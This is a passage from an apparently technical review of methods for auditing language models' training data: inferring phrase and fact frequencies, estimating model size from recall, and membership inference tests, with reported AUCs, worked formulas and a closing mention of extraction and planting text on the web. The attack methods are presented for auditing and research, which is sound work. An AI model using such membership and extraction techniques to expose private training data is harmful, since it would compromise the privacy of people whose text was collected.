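Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Deshmukh and colleagues' rarest phrases were also by far the longest. Suppose every token had a probability of 0.3, however common the phrase:

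| Phrases grouped by Google hits | Average length in tokens | Probability of a phrase that long |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest hits | 11.63 | 0.0000008 |
| Second group | 4.35 | 0.005 |
| Third group | 2.67 | 0.04 |
| Most hits | 1.18 | 0.24 |

This calculation doesn't use frequency, but it still puts the four groups in the right order. Long phrases have few hits and low probabilities, so hit counts and probabilities would be correlated even if the model retained nothing about how often it had seen each phrase.

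Deshmukh and colleagues checked whether the tokenizer explained their result by looking at the number of tokens per word. This identifies unusual words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, but it doesn't account for long phrases such as "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", which has eleven words and therefore a probability that is the product of at least eleven factors. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens would not fully solve the problem, because "Rouge" is almost certain after "Baton" however rare the whole phrase is. A better test would compare only phrases of the same length.

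BERT's results are another reason for caution. BERT's training data consisted of BookCorpus and English Wikipedia, but its probabilities had a rank correlation of only 0.571 with counts in BookCorpus, compared with 0.891 for Dolma, which was created after BERT. Some of the gap arises because many of the phrases tie at zero in BookCorpus. Still, the high correlation with Dolma can't be evidence of how often the phrases appeared in BERT's training data. It shows that BERT gives higher probabilities to phrases that are common in English text generally, or to shorter phrases.

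The names Merullo and colleagues used were much more alike in length, and their test was harder because it required estimating a count within a factor of ten instead of producing a ranking. The probability of an answer also depends on how many other answers would fit. A model can give "Portuguese" a high probability as the language of Brazil partly because few other answers are plausible, while almost any woman's name could complete a sentence about someone's mother.

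Models retain some information about how common each token is. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) locates it in the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. One direction in the space of these states corresponds to how often each token occurs across all contexts. But the study used token frequencies from a copy of the Pile for every model, so it does not test whether this direction could reveal how one developer's corpus differs from another's.

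### Linear relational embeddings

Merullo and colleagues did better with measurements from inside the model. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. Let **s** be the hidden state for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and **o** the final hidden state at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between perform a complicated calculation, *F*. For some relations, a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

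**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**

Here *W* is a table of numbers and **b** is a list of numbers. The formula, called a *linear relational embedding*, is useful because the same *W* and **b** work for nearly every subject in the relation, so the formula that gives "trumpet" for Miles Davis also gives "guitar" for Cat Stevens.

To find *W* and **b**, the researchers took eight examples of the relation and computed the Jacobian, ∂*F*/∂**s**, for each. This is a table of how much each number in **o** changes when each number in **s** changes slightly. They then averaged over the examples:

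*W* = average of ∂*F*/∂**s**

**b** = average of *F*(**s**, *c*) − (∂*F*/∂**s**)**s**

where *c* is the prompt, which includes a few solved examples. Because the average tends to underestimate the slope, they also multiplied *W* by a constant chosen for each relation.

A linear formula is accurate only if *F* is nearly straight across all the subjects in the relation. To see this with single numbers, suppose *F*(*s*) = *s*² and the examples are *s* = 2 and *s* = 3. The slopes are 4 and 6, so *W* is 5, and **b** is the average of −4 and −9, or −6.5. At *s* = 2.5 the formula gives 6, close to the true value of 6.25, but at *s* = 10 it gives 43.5 instead of 100.

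Merullo and colleagues scored each formula in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which the formula gives the same answer as the full model. *Causality* is how often the formula can be used to change the model's answer to a chosen one. For example, the researchers used the formula to work out how to edit the hidden state for "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar".

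"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" fitted linear maps from subject to object representations for 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, and counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data. It measured each map's causality, which is the share of cases where using the map to edit the subject's representation changes the model's answer to the intended object. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had, on average, about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held at every training stage tested, from 41 billion tokens to about 2 trillion.

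If a relation in OLMo-7B has low causality, its pairs probably average fewer than 1,000 co-occurrences. High causality doesn't imply more than 1,000, however, because some relations become linear with fewer. The thresholds are also averages over a whole relation, so they don't give the count for a single pair, such as Will Smith and Caroline Bright. A closed model's threshold is unknown, and the threshold differed fourfold between the two OLMo models, probably because of their size.

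Linearity provides information about frequency that accuracy does not. OLMo-7B correctly named the constellation for 84 percent of stars, though the stars and constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. An auditor who relied on accuracy alone would think these facts were common. Causality, a measure of linearity, was only 44 percent for this relation, which correctly suggests that they were not.

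### From linearity to a count

To estimate counts, Merullo and colleagues used a *random forest*, which averages the estimates of many decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree reaches its estimate through a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements, such as whether causality is above 0.6. The measurements were the model's log probability and accuracy, along with faithfulness, causality and two variants of them. The team tested the forest on relations they had not used to fit it, since names in the same relation tend to have similar counts.

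In OLMo-7B, about 70 percent of the estimates for objects, such as "The Beatles", were within an order of magnitude of the true count. The typical error was a factor of 8, compared with 67 when the forest used only log probability and accuracy. The most useful measurement was a strict form of causality, which counts an edit only if it makes the new answer the model's top prediction.

The more relevant test for an auditor is whether a forest fitted on one model works on another. The researchers fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J as if the Pile were secret, then did the reverse. These are the percentages of estimates within an order of magnitude:

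| Evidence used | Objects, GPT-J | Objects, OLMo | Co-occurrences, GPT-J | Co-occurrences, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity measures | 65 | 49 | 76 | 68 |
| Log probability and accuracy | 42 | 41 | 66 | 60 |
| Always guessing the average | 31 | 41 | 57 | 67 |

For objects in GPT-J, using linearity improved the result from 31 to 65 percent, but in the other direction the gain was only eight points. An auditor of a closed model would not know which gain to expect.

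Co-occurrences are the closest of these quantities to the frequency of a fact, but the evidence that the method can estimate them is weaker. It beat the baseline by 19 points in GPT-J, where both scores varied by 12 to 15 points between tests, and by one point in OLMo. Merullo and colleagues describe the method as barely better than the baseline for this task. It works best for estimating how often "The Beatles" appears anywhere in the corpus, which is a poor guide to how often the corpus contains the fact that John Lennon was the band's singer.

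Individual estimates for GPT-J show how much the errors vary:

| Question | Name counted | Estimate | True count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2 times too low |
| Will Smith's mother | Caroline Bright | 59 | 48 | 1.2 times too high |
| Language of Brazil | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 | 1.5 times too high |
| Prince William's mother | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.7 times too low |
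| Prince Harry's mother | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 times too low |
| Constellation of Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 times too high |

The two estimates of how often Princess Diana's name appears in the same corpus differ by a factor of 44. An auditor who tried both sons would notice the problem, but averaging would not fix it, because the geometric mean of the two estimates is 874, still 31 times too low. For Boötes, the table contains no similar discrepancy to alert an auditor.

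The method also requires the model's weights to compute a Jacobian, so it does not work on models that the public can use only through a company's service. The auditor needs at least eight other pairs with the same relation, and the relation should be factual. The correlation between causality and co-occurrences was 0.82 for factual relations but only 0.42 for commonsense ones, such as the colour of a fruit.

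Finally, the auditor has to guess how many tokens the model trained on. Merullo and colleagues scaled their estimates by the ratio of the two models' training tokens, so doubling the guess for a closed model doubles every estimated count. This scaling may not be right. GPT-J needed more co-occurrences than OLMo-7B for a relation to become linear, even though it trained on far less text, which suggests that the absolute number of co-occurrences matters more than their relative frequency. If so, the estimates may need no scaling. For a closed model trained on 15 trillion tokens, scaling multiplies every estimate based on OLMo by more than seven.

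### Embeddings of single tokens

An auditor who has the model's weights can also estimate how often a single token appeared in the training data by using the length of its embedding, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its values.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, applied this to the tokens for single bytes, which models use to spell out characters missing from their vocabulary. They estimated the frequencies of ordinary tokens from 540 megabytes of public text. For each byte token, they found the ordinary tokens with almost the same embedding length and used their median frequency as the estimate.

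The method was very good at identifying tokens that never appeared in the training data. Thirteen byte values can never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. In all four models the researchers examined, the tokens for those 13 bytes had much shorter embeddings than the tokens for the other 115 bytes that encode non-English characters and symbols.

The estimates were less reliable for frequencies above zero. The median estimate was within about 12 percent of the figure from public text for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, but four times lower for Qwen3.8-27B and 50 to 60 times lower for Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B. The figure from public text is itself an estimate, because the researchers had to assume what mix of languages and sources each developer used.

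The large errors arise because embeddings get longer as frequency increases, but only up to a point. In Qwen3.8-27B, the typical length rises from 0.78 for tokens that appear about six times per billion to 1.11 for those that appear about 180,000 times, then falls to 1.05 for the most common tokens. A length of 1.05 could therefore correspond to either of two very different frequencies. Length peaks at a lower frequency in Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same vocabulary, so an auditor can't assume that one model's peak applies to another. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found a similar peak in the output embeddings of OLMo-1B, at around 10,000 occurrences, after 20 billion tokens of training. The model's input embeddings had hardly changed by then, so the choice between input and output embeddings also matters.

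Like a tokenizer's merges, these lengths apply to tokens and not to full names or facts.

### Inferring model size from recall

Recall depends on a model's size as well as on how often a fact appeared in its training data, so an auditor who wants to estimate the frequency has to know or assume something about size. Two papers from 2026 instead assume that a fact appears about equally often in every model's training data, and use recall to estimate how many weights a closed model has.

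Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the research field of little-cited computer scientists. Using 93 open-weight models of known size, Li fitted the line

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(number of weights) + constant

so each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 percent, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A ten-point change in accuracy would change the estimate more than fourfold.

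Li has already had to correct the paper, which originally deducted points for wrong answers. Two outside readers found that its code did not calculate the scores as the paper described, and that the estimates for leading commercial models were sensitive to the size of the deduction. In response, Li dropped the deduction, removed ambiguous questions and now emphasizes ranges. The revised paper reports that changing the deduction can change the estimates by a factor of two or three, with little effect on how well the line fits the open-weight models. A good fit on models of known size is therefore weak evidence that the estimates for closed models are right.

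Without the deduction for wrong answers, a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. The estimated size is then about 892 billion weights for Claude Opus 4.5 and 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model. Refusals would similarly mislead an auditor by making well-known facts look rare.

The correction did not address the assumption about frequency. Li acknowledges that the method needs models to have had roughly similar training. But Li explains why models know some facts and not others by "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state the specific fact in a form the model can retrieve. For prominent institutions and places, models correctly answered 73 percent of questions about names but only 47 percent of questions about founding years. Li suggests that texts about a famous bridge nearly always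 name it but rarely mention when it opened. Models also recalled founding years better than prominence would predict for journals, and worse for towns.

Li could not observe how often researchers appeared in the training data and relied on proxies such as citations. Citations had a rank correlation of 0.575 with the number of models that recognized a researcher. If frequency explains why models recall one fact and not another, it could also explain why one developer's model recalls more than another's.

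*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by using only famous texts. The method gives a model between 4 and 24 words from one of 37 works, such as *Hamlet* or the US Constitution, and checks whether it produces the next word. Nikolić combined the results into a single index and fitted a curve relating that index to model size for 19 open-weight models. When he left each model out of the fit in turn, he could estimate its size within a factor of two. For closed models, the paper reports only lower bounds.

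This works for frequency only if famous texts are about equally common in every corpus. Nikolić could not check that directly, so he tested whether models agree on which famous texts are easiest to continue. They do, with an average rank correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.428 for four obscure texts. But this agreement is not evidence of equal exposure, because the order could stay the same even if one developer's corpus contained every famous text ten times as often as another's. Repetitive texts are also easier for any model to predict. Rankings of only four texts vary a lot by chance, so the obscure texts are a weak comparison.

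Counts from open corpora give a reason to doubt the assumption. Nikolić's list includes the Sherlock Holmes stories, but Nik Khah's sentence from those stories was about thirty times rarer, relative to corpus size, in OLMo-mix than in the Pile.

### One score, two unknowns

The Hubble model with 8 billion weights scored the same on passages with 16 copies as the model with 1 billion weights did on passages with 64. Someone who saw only that score could not tell whether it came from the larger model and 16 copies or the smaller model and 64, and asking more questions of the same kind would not help.

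This could explain why the two methods for estimating size rank GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in opposite orders. Li puts GPT-4.1 at about 2.2 trillion weights and Sonnet 4.6 at 766 billion. Nikolić's curve, before he converts its results to lower bounds, gives 122 billion for GPT-4.1 and 563 billion for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4.1 is almost three times as large as Sonnet 4.6 by Li's estimates and less than a quarter as large by Nikolić's.

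Training data would explain this reversal if Anthropic used more literary text and OpenAI used more of the sources that state obscure facts. But refusals may also have lowered Sonnet's score on Li's questions, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.1 not to continue books word for word. Nikolić's curve also tends to underestimate models that use only some of their weights for each token. The scores alone can't separate these causes.

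Li's line already assumes a typical frequency, so using a model size taken from it to estimate a fact's frequency would be circular. An auditor needs to get the size from another source. An open-weight model's size is public, which removes one unknown, though the timing and wording of the text still affect recall. Outsiders can estimate a closed model's size from its prices and speed, but Li notes that these estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

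Nikolić's rankings suggest a way to compare texts within one model, which avoids the need to know the model's size. If most models continue *Hamlet* more accurately than *The Great Gatsby* and one model does the reverse, that model's corpus may have had an unusually large share of *Gatsby*. The lowest rank correlation between any two of his models was 0.603, so some rankings differ enough to investigate. But someone would first have to check on open corpora that such differences follow the number of copies, and even then the method would only compare the two books, without giving a count for either.

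## Membership tests and the number of copies

Most membership tests compute a score for a text and compare it with a threshold to decide whether the text was in the training data. Scores tend to rise with the number of copies, so an auditor could try using the score itself as a rough count. The accuracy of that count depends on what else affects the score.

### How the tests work

The simplest test uses the loss. For a text of *n* tokens, where *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the model gives token *i* after the tokens before it,

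loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ*)

If a model gives five tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01, the loss is 1.50. The test labels a text a member if its loss is below the threshold, so predictable English often passes even if it wasn't in the training data. A variant called Zlib divides the loss by the text's compressed size, using a standard compression program, so that repetitive text is less likely to pass just because it is predictable.

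*Min-K%*, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024), averages the log probabilities of the least probable *K* percent of tokens. With *K* at 40, the example above keeps the tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01, and the score is −3.11. The reasoning is that unfamiliar text usually contains a few very improbable words, and training on the text makes those words more probable. A later version, Min-K%++, first adjusts each token's log probability for the average and spread of the log probabilities of all possible next tokens.

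*DC-PDD*, from *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), corrects for common words with a proxy count. It takes each token's frequency *f* in a public corpus and averages

−*p*(*xᵢ*) ln *f*(*xᵢ*)

over the first occurrence of each token in the text, with a cap on very large values. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 0.9. If the token makes up 5 percent of ordinary text, it adds 2.7 to the sum. If it makes up one token in a million, it adds 12.4, because a confident prediction of a rare word is better evidence that the model has seen the passage.

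Other tests compare the target model with a *reference model* that did not train on the text. If both find the text easy, it is probably just easy. The likelihood ratio attack, or *LiRA*, from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), uses many reference models, about half of them trained with the text and half without. It fits a bell curve to the scores of each group and computes

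*q*ᵢₙ(*s*) / *q*ₒᵤₜ(*s*)

where *s* is the target model's score and the two *q*'s are the heights of the curves at that score. Suppose the text's loss averages 2.9 in models trained with it and 3.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.9, the ratio is only 1.65, which is weak evidence of membership.

All of these tests need the log probability of a text that the auditor supplies, which the large commercial services rarely provide.

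### Why early scores were too high

Membership tests could score well on the first benchmarks without detecting membership. WikiMIA, which appeared in the same paper as Min-K%, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. The newer articles mention people and events that the older ones could not, so a test can use those mentions to separate the two groups. Researchers reported AUCs of around 0.8 on benchmarks of this kind.

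*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) instead compared the Pile's training text with text its developers had held out. Most tests on the Pythia models were barely better than guessing. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) found that classifiers that never query the model could beat the published tests on several benchmarks by using clues such as dates and style. A review, *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus et al., 2024), traced much of the apparent success to benchmarks whose creators had chosen members and non-members after the model was trained.

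In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these clues by matching members and non-members of OLMo 2's training data for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality. They also discarded non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A classifier given only the words of each text had an AUC of 0.50, so the matching worked. Of the 18 tests, Zlib had the best average AUC, at 0.68. DC-PDD scored 0.67, Min-K% 0.66, plain loss 0.65 and Min-K%++ 0.56.

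When the researchers dropped the matching, scores changed by as much as 0.42. On a set of web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for plain loss and fell by 0.31 for Zlib. An auditor who uses an unmatched comparison set therefore can't assume that any error will make the result too high.

### Stronger tests

The weak results might mean that the tests were poor or that one exposure leaves little to detect. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on samples of C4. For each attack they trained 128 models, each on a different random half of a pool of texts, so about 64 of them had trained on each text. They then ran LiRA against another model trained in the same way, under more favourable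 conditions than an auditor of a closed model could arrange.

When the models processed each text once, with 20 training tokens per weight, the best AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and the AUC for the largest model was 0.553. In a separate test, doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 percent. Repetition helped much more, raising the AUC for a model with 140 million weights from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

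The verdicts on individual texts were unstable. Hayes and colleagues measured how often the test recognized each member across training runs with different random seeds, which change the order of the training text. For many members the rate was close to one half, and the standard deviation averaged 14 percentage points. The test could therefore recognize a member in one run and miss it in another. A closed model comes from a single run, so an auditor would not notice this instability. Even among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 287 were not in the training data.

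Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used a closer reference model in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining with documents inserted from arXiv, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. To choose the insertions, they paired documents of similar source, length and difficulty and picked one from each pair at random. They used the published OLMo 2 model as the reference because it had processed the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions.

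After one exposure, the inserted document's log probability per token rose by an average of 0.022 more than its partner's, which makes each token about 2 percent more probable. The inserted document had the larger rise in 85 percent of pairs. But documents varied so much that a test with one threshold for all of them identified only 3.8 percent of members while flagging 1 percent of non-members. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the share of members identified to 8.8 percent.

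The AUC was 0.767 with this ideal reference and 0.603 with the model's own checkpoint from before the final stage. Without any reference, the AUC was 0.519 for loss and 0.527 for Min-K%. The developer of a closed model might release an earlier checkpoint, but rarely releases the data and code needed to train a closer reference.

Some much higher published scores come from *fine-tuning* and do not carry over to pretraining data. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a small dataset, often in several passes. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for three passes over a small set of Wikipedia text.

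### Scores when researchers set the number of copies

Because Wei and colleagues assigned copy counts at random, the Hubble models show how scores respond to the count alone. These are AUCs for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, with zero-copy texts as non-members:

| Copies | Book passages, loss | Book passages, Min-K%++ | Biographies, loss | MMLU questions, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
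| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 0.949 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Membership tests can barely detect a text that appeared once in the training data, but they clearly detect one that appeared 64 times. Between those counts, detection depends heavily on the type of text. The tests reach an AUC of 0.65 with about 4 copies of a biography but need roughly twice as many copies of a book passage. More copies do not always make a text easier to detect, since the AUC of Min-K%++ on book passages drops as the count rises from 64 to 256. Min-K%++ was usually the best of the four tests that Wei and colleagues tried but one of the weaker ones in *OLMo-Detect*, so an auditor can't choose a test by its results on a single benchmark.

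Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers more than once and compared them with the ideal reference:

| Copies | Average rise in log probability per token, beyond the partner's | Members caught when 1 percent of non-members are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6 percent |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14 percent |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41 percent |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79 percent |

The average rise was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. The detection rates for repeated papers are approximate because each level had only about 100 pairs. All the copies came in the last 50 billion tokens of training, and eight copies spread over the previous 4 trillion tokens would probably leave a weaker trace.

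### Scores on natural text

Nik Khah tested whether the number of copies shows up in the loss when nobody has controlled it. The members were sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, with exact counts from OLMo-mix. Most of the non-members were the same sentences with one word replaced by a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house", which Nik Khah kept only if the new sentence had no copies. These are the results for loss on OLMo-2 1B:

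| Members | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 copies | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 copies | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 copies | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median of 1,192 copies | 0.83 |

The AUC for all the ordinary sentences together was 0.60. The differences between the first three groups were within the margin of error, so a hundredfold increase in copies had no visible effect. The famous lines had a higher AUC, but there were only twelve of them, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.65 to 0.98.

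Even 0.60 probably overstates how much the loss reveals about membership. The original sentence had a lower loss than its edited version in at least 92 percent of pairs, by a median of about 0.4 per token. If memorization were the cause, the gap should widen with more copies, but in the 1B and 7B models it was about the same for sentences with a few copies as for those with hundreds. A better explanation is that the author's word fits better than the replacement. "Quite a week", from Jane Austen, is more natural than "rather a week", whether or not the novel was in the training data. A test that compared each sentence with its own edit would mostly measure word choice, even though being right more than nine times in ten would make it look like an excellent membership test.

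Thirteen of the non-members were unedited sentences from the novels, and OLMo-mix contained no copies of them. Their median loss was 3.64, lower than the members' 4.23. Thirteen sentences are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the edits caused much of the apparent signal.

The choice of non-members also affected the AUC for the twelve famous lines, which was 0.83 against one-word edits and 0.94 against modern sentences that Nik Khah wrote as non-members. The modern sentences differ from the famous lines in style as well as membership, and the model's loss reflects both differences.

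### The same sentence in two models

Nik Khah's most careful test avoids comparing different sentences. It uses 747 sentences and two families of models, OLMo-2, trained on OLMo-mix, and Pythia, trained on the Pile. For each sentence, Nik Khah calculated two differences:

loss in OLMo-2 − loss in Pythia

ln(copies in OLMo-mix + 1) − ln(copies in the Pile + 1)

For a *Moby-Dick* sentence with 100 copies in OLMo-mix and 10 in the Pile, the second difference is 2.2. For a Sherlock Holmes sentence with 5 and 14 copies, respectively, it is −0.9. If copies lower the loss, OLMo-2 should do relatively better on the *Moby-Dick* sentence. A sentence's difficulty affects both models, so it largely cancels out.

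One family might still handle Melville's prose better for reasons unrelated to copies, so Nik Khah compared sentences only with others from the same book. The rank correlation between the two differences was −0.08 for the 7B models, which was statistically significant, and −0.07 for the larger pair (13 and 12 billion weights), which was not. Both correlations have the expected sign, but the number of copies explains less than one percent of the variation in loss.

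Comparing whole books gives a stronger correlation of −0.94 for the 7B models, but it is based on six data points. The correlation also weakens to −0.49 for the larger pair of models, although larger models generally memorize more. This suggests that the pattern between books comes from how each model family handles an author's style.

The famous lines are common in both corpora, so their low loss could come from the copies or from other features of famous lines. An auditor can isolate the effect of the copies for ordinary sentences, because their counts differ between the corpora, but that effect is tiny.

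The study tested models with at most 13 billion weights on twelve famous lines and sentences from six English novels. It ran the largest models at reduced precision. Some results suggest that bigger models retain a clearer trace. For the famous lines, the gap between original and edit grew from 0.55 in the 1B model to 0.79 in the 7B and 0.93 in the 13B. The 13B model was also the only one in which the gap rose with the number of copies across all the sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody has published the same test on one.

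### Why random insertion and natural text give different results

In Hubble, 64 copies are easy to detect, but several hundred are barely detectable in Nik Khah's study. Much of this difference is due to dilution, because Nik Khah's model, OLMo-2 1B, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as the largest Hubble corpus. If relative frequency determines retention, the 100 to 999 copies in Nik Khah's top group are equivalent to about 12 to 125 in Hubble. Model size also matters, since the 1B Hubble model needed four times as many copies as the 8B model to reach the same score. Allowing for both, the top group corresponds to about 3 to 31 copies in the 8B Hubble model, for which the loss test on book passages scores from about 0.55 to well above 0.73. Nik Khah's observed score of 0.57 is near the bottom of that range.

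Text length probably explains some of the remaining difference. For papers inserted once, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.587 from the first 16 tokens and 0.726 from the first 4,096. Nik Khah's sentences are about 16 tokens long, while Hubble's passages are much longer.

Hubble's tests also matched its training more closely, because Wei and colleagues inserted each passage as a separate document and tested it in the same form. Nik Khah scored each sentence on its own, although a sentence from the middle of a novel follows pages of other text in training. An exact search also misses near-copies, and the resulting errors in the counts would weaken the correlation further. In *OLMo-Detect*, too, texts counted as non-members shared about 5 percent of their 13-token sequences with the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026)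 calls exact membership "a blurred target" because of near-duplication.

None of this conflicts with Hubble's finding that more copies lower the loss. But an auditor has to estimate the number of copies from the loss, using natural text and with no control over other factors. Nik Khah's setting is much closer to the auditor's than Hubble's is.

### Tests for names and facts

An auditor may want to know whether a person, rather than a particular passage, appeared in the training data. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) introduces a test for this that needs only the text of a model's replies. The tester gives the model a person's name and up to 20 related names, asks who the person is, and repeats the question with the related names reordered or some left out. If the answers stay similar, the test labels the person a member of the training data. On OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model,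 the AUC reached 0.97 for people and 0.89 for organizations.

The choice of non-members makes these scores hard to interpret. Zhu and Yang created non-members by joining half of one real name to half of another and adding clues from unrelated Wikipedia pages. A model could give inconsistent answers only because the clues don't belong together. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, sometimes replied that the list looked like "a random assortment of names and dates". A real person missing from the training data would have clues that fit together, such as a home town, an employer and a sister. The study does not show that the test could recognize such a person as a non-member.

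Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025) used better-matched non-members in *EL-MIA*. They trained Pythia models on sentences containing personal details, then made the non-members by replacing one detail, such as a name or phone number, with another of the same type. After one pass through the training data, standard tests had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.54, because they average over the whole sentence, and almost all of it is unchanged.

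Their own method compares the candidate *e* with *N* alternatives of the same type in the same context *S*:

ln *P*(*e* | *S*) − ln[(1/*N*) Σ *P*(*e*′ᵢ | *S*)]

For Will Smith's mother, this would mean comparing the probabilities of "Caroline Bright" and other women's names. The best version, which scores the words after the detail, had an AUC of 0.64 when the false details had not appeared in the training data and 0.61 when they had appeared there in other sentences. The method therefore has some trouble telling a fact's co-occurrences from separate mentions of the name, even in a model that had just been trained on the test sentences.

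### What a positive result is worth

The meaning of a positive result depends on how likely the text was to be in the training data to begin with. Suppose a test flags 5 percent of members and 1 percent of non-members, which is similar to what Banaei and colleagues achieved for single exposures. An auditor runs it on 10,000 passages:

| | Half are members | 5 percent are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 250 | 25 |
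| Non-members flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Chance that a flagged passage is a member | 83 percent | 21 percent |

The test is the same in both columns, but in the second, four out of five passages it flags are not members. A negative result provides almost no information in either case. Unflagged passages still have a 49 percent chance of being members in the first column and a 4.8 percent chance in the second.

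An auditor of a closed model has to estimate the starting probability from other evidence, such as how many similar passages appear in open corpora.

A positive result is even less informative about the number of copies. Suppose that of 10,000 papers, 9,000 are absent from the training data, 900 appear once and 100 appear eight times. At Banaei and colleagues' detection rates, the test would flag 90 absent papers, 54 that appear once and 79 that appear eight times. The most likely number of copies for a flagged paper would be zero, followed by eight and then one.

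### Why a score is not a count

The score is more informative than a yes or a no, but it still can't give a count for one text. For example, a paper's log probability might rise by 0.080 per token more than its partner's, which is the average for four copies. Banaei and colleagues' results imply a standard deviation between pairs of about 0.038 for one copy, 0.045 for two, 0.053 for four and 0.072 for eight. If the differences follow a bell curve, this score is 1.3 times as likely with four copies as with two, 2.2 times as likely as with one, and 2.5 times as likely as with eight. If papers with one copy were three times as common as papers with four, one copy would be a better guess than four. These figures come from a setting with an almost perfect reference model and a matched partner for every paper.

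Without matched partners, the score can indicate copies that do not exist. In the same experiment, the log probability of arXiv papers that the researchers had not inserted rose by an average of 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Two copies of a paper raise its log probability 0.040 per token above its partner's, so an auditor who ignored the partners would conclude that an absent paper had appeared about twice.

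Text with more copies can be harder to detect than a different type of text with fewer. In *OLMo-Detect*, web pages that occurred nine times in the training data had an average AUC of 0.62 on the more effective tests. A set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, which occurred 1.25 times on average, had an average AUC of 0.90. Shi and colleagues conclude that the number of copies does not explain which data is easiest to detect. Rewritten versions of the problems, which an exact count would miss, may partly explain their higher AUC.

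Averaging over many texts removes much of the random variation. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection had been used once. With 100 pairs, the average rise for four copies would have a standard error of about 0.005, small enough to tell four copies from two or eight. But averaging does not correct for a poor comparison group. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers that were not in the training data with Stack Exchange posts, they wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

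An average also doesn't show how the copies are distributed. A rise of 0.080 could come from 100 papers with four copies each, or from 50 with eight copies and 50 with none. Banaei and colleagues could convert a rise of 0.080 into four copies only because they had inserted papers a known number of times into the same model's training data. An outsider can't insert papers into a closed model's training data, except by planting text on the web before the developer collects it.

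## Reproduced passages and planted strings

An auditor may be able to show that a text appeared in the training data even if they can't estimate how many times. The most direct evidence is *extraction*, getting a model to write out a passage of its training data. Extraction requires only the text of the model's replies, so it suits closed models better than tests based on loss.

### Extraction and copies

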